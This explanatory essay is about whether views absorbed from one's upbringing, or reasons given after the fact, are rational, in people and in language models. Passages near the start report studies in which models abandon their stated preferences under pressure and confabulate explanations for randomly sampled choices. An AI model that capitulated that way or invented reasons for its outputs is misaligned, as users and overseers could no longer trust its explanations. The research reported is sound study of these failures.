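People often give reasons that had no part in their decisions, so a model that does the same might be no worse than people in this respect. The best-known evidence is an experiment on choice blindness by Petter Johansson and others. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, many confidently gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

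In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found much the same when people compared answers written by AI. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then justified their choice, but in 200 cases the answer they were shown to justify was the one they had rejected. They noticed 9% of the swaps. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. People seem to keep better track of positions they care about, so the results for faces probably understate how much they know about their convictions.

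Wu then calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, far less often than people missed the swaps. The comparison favors the models because their original choice and reasons were still in the context. When Wu kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the rate rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Under explicit pressure, the median model gave up its preference in 91.4% of cases.

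*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) matches the human experiment more closely. The researchers let random sampling determine a model's choice, then asked the model to explain it. The explanations supported whichever choice had been sampled. But when the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason for it beforehand, the model reported that reason. Models can therefore report a reason that is available to them, but they also produce reasons when none is available.

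People also give reasons after the fact, so the habit isn't peculiar to machines, but this doesn't show that a particular model's reasons produced its view. Such reasons can also affect what someone goes on to think. In later choice-blindness studies that Wu describes, people who had been given reversed political answers to defend then shifted their voting intentions. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so an argument that played no part in forming a view may likewise help keep it in place for the rest of a conversation.

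## Is an absorbed view an unreasoned one?

People absorb views too, and philosophers debated whether this discredits those views long before language models existed. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that most people rely on the opinion of their own party, church or class, although other ages and countries have thought the opposite. According to Mill, it never troubles them that they came to trust their particular group by accident. The same causes that made a man a Churchman (a member of the Church of England) in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

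Mill's Churchman may never have heard a serious argument for Buddhism. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a harder case, in which both sides knew the arguments.

### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford attached great importance to the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on something more ("All bachelors are tetchy"). In his second year Cohen read an attack on this distinction by Quine, who taught at Harvard. He studied Quine's arguments closely and decided they were not good.

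Cohen later reflected that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. He couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

Cohen had worked through the arguments for his view. He suspected that students at each university found the local arguments more impressive because their teachers presented them in person. If so, exposure can affect how strong an argument seems, and a view someone reached through argument may still depend on where she heard the arguments.

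Cohen saw the same problem in religion and in the egalitarian politics he had learned from his communist upbringing in Montreal. Suppose identical twins grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to reply. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would have swapped religions. Cohen thought this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions, and that it should also trouble people without a twin, since they can easily imagine one.

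### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. A simple version is:

1. I hold this view because of my upbringing.
2. My upbringing does not track the truth of the matter. It would have given me this view whether or not the view was true.
3. So I should be less confident in the view.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone. If a person's upbringing would have produced the view whether or not it was true, then by Bayes's rule her holding it is no evidence that it is true. But she may have other evidence. Someone raised to believe that the Earth is round, for example, can still look at photographs taken from space.

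Cohen's own version deals with this by comparing grounds. He held that a person lacks good reason to hold a view rather than its rival if she can't justifiably think her grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view. Many Catholics would admit, on reflection, that Presbyterians have grounds about as good as theirs, and that only upbringing explains why they believe differently. Their belief in Catholicism rather than Presbyterianism would then be irrational. Belief in a round Earth passes this test because the grounds for it are far better than those for a flat one.

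Cohen was not sure this argument was sound. He couldn't easily fault its premises, but he struggled to accept its conclusion because people don't normally consider thoughtful Catholics or socialists irrational. One possible answer is that believers know the case for their own side in more depth than outsiders do, but Cohen replied that their opponents know the opposite case in equal depth. Another answer is to give up only religious and political convictions, as hopelessly emotional. The example of Oxford and Harvard counts against that, since few people get emotional about analytic truths.

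### When an origin is evidence of error

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both helps cause the belief and justifies it. An explanation of why someone believes something can therefore support the belief, undermine it or do neither.

According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016), White thinks that learning about one's upbringing is worrying only because it reveals something else, such as disagreement. White grants that Cohen should still worry if Harvard had no graduate students but he had good reason to think that any it admitted would reject the analytic-synthetic distinction. The worry, though, is again that intelligent people who studied the arguments would disagree with him. White also resists the demand that people find grounds for trusting their reasoning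 that don't depend on that reasoning. Nobody could meet this demand for everything, so accepting it would lead to a very general scepticism.

Vavova replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence of error. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out about it would have good reason to doubt their beliefs.

In her main example, a participant in an experiment watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and finds the data convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to interpret the data in a particular way, but they won't say which half she was in. She can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been lucky.

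Some made-up numbers show how much the news might matter. Suppose unprimed participants find the data convincing 90% of the time if pet therapy works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, while participants primed to believe in it always do. A participant who began at 50% and then found the data convincing should be 90% confident before she hears about the priming. Afterwards, her odds should be:

odds = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1

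This is a confidence of about 63%. The data still count for something, but much less than they seemed to.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it relies on neither the belief nor the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people would have to revise whenever they lacked independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody can independently rule out being a brain in a vat, so the stricter rule would undermine every belief. Her own rule requires evidence that an error is likely, not just possible.

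She tests the rule on several versions of Cohen's situation:

| What Cohen knows | Should he be less confident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A cook at one of the universities puts a drug in the food that causes false beliefs, but he doesn't know which university | Yes | He has a 50% chance of having eaten the drug |
| The universities are equally good, but their students reach opposite conclusions | Yes | One group is wrong, and it could be his |
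| Harvard students are more likely to fall for a charismatic teacher | No | The error is more likely to be at Harvard |
| Everything else he believes rests on the distinction | No | He has nothing independent left to judge by |

Vavova thinks the second version is probably closest to Cohen's real situation, provided there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound.

The fourth version is hard to apply to worldviews, because a person who sets aside her belief in God and everything she has inferred from it may have little left to judge her upbringing by. Vavova designed her rule for local errors and leaves global ones to the debate about scepticism. But then the more thoroughly a sect shapes its members' beliefs, the less the rule requires them to revise.

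Other philosophers think a belief's origin can matter less, or matter differently. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, so two people could disagree about abortion because of their upbringings without either being irrational. Vavova answers that they might still violate their own standards, for example through wishful thinking, and notes that Schoenfield herself thinks Cohen may have reason to suspect this of himself. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is a reason to investigate further but does not justify giving the belief up. Further investigation seems a sensible response to Cohen's discovery, though he had already investigated the question more thoroughly than most people would.

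### What makes a reason someone's own

A person can have a good reason for a belief and still not hold it for that reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of Anna and Barry, two students who have done equally well in a course. Both believe that they will get an A, but Anna believes it because of her marks and Barry because he hopes it is true. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation.

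The reason doesn't have to be a good one. In an example from *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby expects to be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a terrible reason but still his reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has those beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them.

On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces it or keeps it in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares the reason to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The main difficulty is that something can cause a belief in the wrong way to count as the reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, becomes flustered, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't his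 reason for it.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, outlines two alternatives. On the doxastic account, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on whether the reason seems good to the person. On the dispositional account, it depends roughly on whether the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason.

Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer makes it harder to choose between causal and doxastic accounts. The lawyer comes to believe that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. He then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion and sees that it works. But he badly wants to believe that the culprit has been caught, so only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone sustain the belief. Ye's theory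 combines the two accounts by requiring that the reason cause the belief, and that it do so because the person believes it supports the conclusion.

On most of these accounts, a person can absorb a view first and hold it for reasons later. A girl raised by vegetarians may believe at six that eating meat is wrong because her parents say so. At twenty she reads the research on pain in pigs. If the research now helps sustain her view because she thinks it supports that view, then she holds the view partly for that reason, even though she got it from her parents.

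She might also keep the view out of loyalty to her parents if the research turned out to be wrong. The dispositional account then implies that she doesn't base it on the research, but a causal account can still allow that she does. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either the research or her loyalty would be enough to sustain the view. Overdetermination also complicates experiments that delete a model's chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have had no effect, or it may have been one of two causes that were each sufficient to produce the answer.

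### Taking other people's word

Most of what people believe comes from what others tell them, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. Philosophers call this testimony. Few people can remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, and fewer have checked, but people still seem justified in believing it. If knowledge required working through an argument for each belief, most people would know very little geography, history or medicine.

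Philosophers disagree about why such trust is reasonable. David Hume thought people should trust testimony because experience has shown it to be reliable, and only as far as it has. Thomas Reid thought people may trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Reid's view fits small children better, since they have to believe people before they know how reliable anyone has been. It also resembles Vavova's rule, because both let people keep a belief until they get evidence that something has gone wrong.

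Testimony about tigers differs from testimony about God in a way that matters for the debunking argument. People say that tigers live in Asia because somebody saw them there, so a child's belief about tigers depends on the facts, and she would have learned the same thing in London or Peking. What she learned about God would have depended on where she grew up, so at least some upbringings must teach something false. Agreement within one community is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbours who all trust the same preacher are not independent witnesses.

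Moral testimony can also give someone a correct view without the reasons for it. Someone who accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may be right, but she can't say what makes it wrong or whether the same applies to oysters. If the friend had told her instead that a mushroom was poisonous, she would know all she needed in order to leave it alone. Philosophers disagree about how much the missing reasons matter, but without them a moral view can be well supported by trust and still be hard to apply to new cases.

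### How often people leave the religion of their childhood

Upbringing doesn't always settle a person's religion for good, though Mill's remark can give that impression. Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025), based partly on a survey of 36,908 adults, reports that about 35% of US adults no longer have the religious identity they were raised in, 56% still identify with their childhood religion, and 9% grew up without a religion and still have none. The 35% includes the 3% who grew up without a religion and later joined one, but not people who moved between Protestant denominations, such as Methodists who became Baptists.

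Estimates depend on what counts as a change. The Washington Times (2025) describes another Pew study, covering 36 countries, in which the rate was just under 30% of adults in the United States and 50% in South Korea. The American figure is probably lower because the study used a narrower definition. According to The Christian Post's *Over a fifth of adults have left religious groups*, it counted only people who left religion entirely or moved to a different major religious group.

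Upbringing still makes a large difference. Among Americans raised in a religion, 82% of those from the most religious households have kept it, compared with 47% of those from the least religious. Of those who remember their childhood experience of religion as mostly positive, 84% have stayed, compared with 24% of those who remember it as mostly negative. Pew Research Center points out that leaving a religion could affect how people remember it, as well as the reverse.

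People often cite belief as a reason for keeping or leaving a religion. In a second survey, of 8,937 adults, 64% of those who had kept their childhood religion called believing its teachings an extremely or very important reason, and 39% said the same of familiarity. Among those who had left, 46% gave similar weight to no longer believing the teachings, and 38% to gradually drifting away. But saying that you stay because you believe the teachings doesn't explain why you believe them. The experiments on choice blindness also found that people sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choices.

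Of Americans who have changed religion, 85% did so by age 30, and 46% did so as children or teenagers. If good arguments were the main cause, one might expect more changes later in life, when people have had longer to hear them. But young adults often leave home and meet people who disagree with them, so they tend to encounter new arguments and new surroundings at the same time.

No comparable figure exists for language models. Geng and colleagues recorded changes of position that lasted only within a single conversation, whereas someone who leaves a religion still holds the new position in every later conversation.

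### Do these standards apply to language models?

In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists distinguish arational systems from irrational ones. Their example of an arational system is a toaster, because no standards of rationality apply to it. A system is irrational if the standards apply and it fails to meet them, as with a person who holds contradictory beliefs.

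Some critics think that language models only reproduce text and have no convictions to justify. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether models are justified in their opinions, but people who rely on those opinions still need to know how reliable they are. Deer tracks in snow are good evidence of deer because deer made them, even though the snow knows nothing. A model's statement that eating meat is wrong would be good evidence only if whatever produced it were similarly connected to whether eating meat is wrong.

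Hofweber and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They grant, for the sake of argument, that models have internal states that represent the world, but deny that this is enough for belief, because a belief, unlike a daydream, is defective if it is false. A base model's internal states can represent the world falsely without being defective, as long as they help to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

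In their view, post-training can change this if it rewards a model for truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or pretraining it on text that someone selected for being true, might have the same effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. The difficulty is greater for contested moral questions, because Bhatia and colleagues found that popular preference data seldom ranks answers by their stance. Training could therefore reward a model for truthful answers about capital cities but mostly for tactful ones about the ethics of eating meat. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, the model might then have beliefs about capital cities but none about whether eating meat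 is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to coherence. People should avoid contradictions because the world they are trying to represent contains none. A base model that contradicts itself may be accurately modelling its pretraining corpus, which contains many contradictions. But a model trained to be truthful should be consistent.

Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and compare the probability of all the ways of saying yes with that of all the ways of saying no:

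credence in *p* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

Suppose a model is asked whether eating meat is wrong, and it gives a probability of 0.3 to versions of "yes", 0.1 to versions of "no", and 0.6 to replies that take no side. Its credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A model that took no side 98% of the time, and split the rest in the same proportion, would also get 0.75. The formula excludes evasive answers by design, but this means it doesn't distinguish a model trained to evade the question from one that has suspended judgement.

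If a model is supposed to be accurate, its credences should obey the laws of probability. The usual argument for this uses the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that oysters feel pain and 0.6 that they don't, which add up to more than 1. If oysters feel pain, its score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If they don't, it is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score about 0.41 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always be improved on in this way.

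Testing whether a model meets these standards is difficult because its two kinds of training conflict. A model that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational, or it may have accurately learned a corpus that contains contradictions. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues pretrained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the number of contradictions. The model's probabilities seemed to vary with how incoherent the text was.

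They treat changes of belief differently from coherence at a single time. When developers retrain a model or edit its weights to alter a belief, the change comes from outside, and the model is not responding to a reason. Its resulting beliefs should still be coherent, however it came to have them.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think Bayes's rule applies to language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. People get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others in conversation, and models have no perception of their own. But models do receive messages from people, and there is no obvious reason these couldn't count as testimony. Later work, such as *BASIL* and BeliefTrack, treats these messages as evidence.
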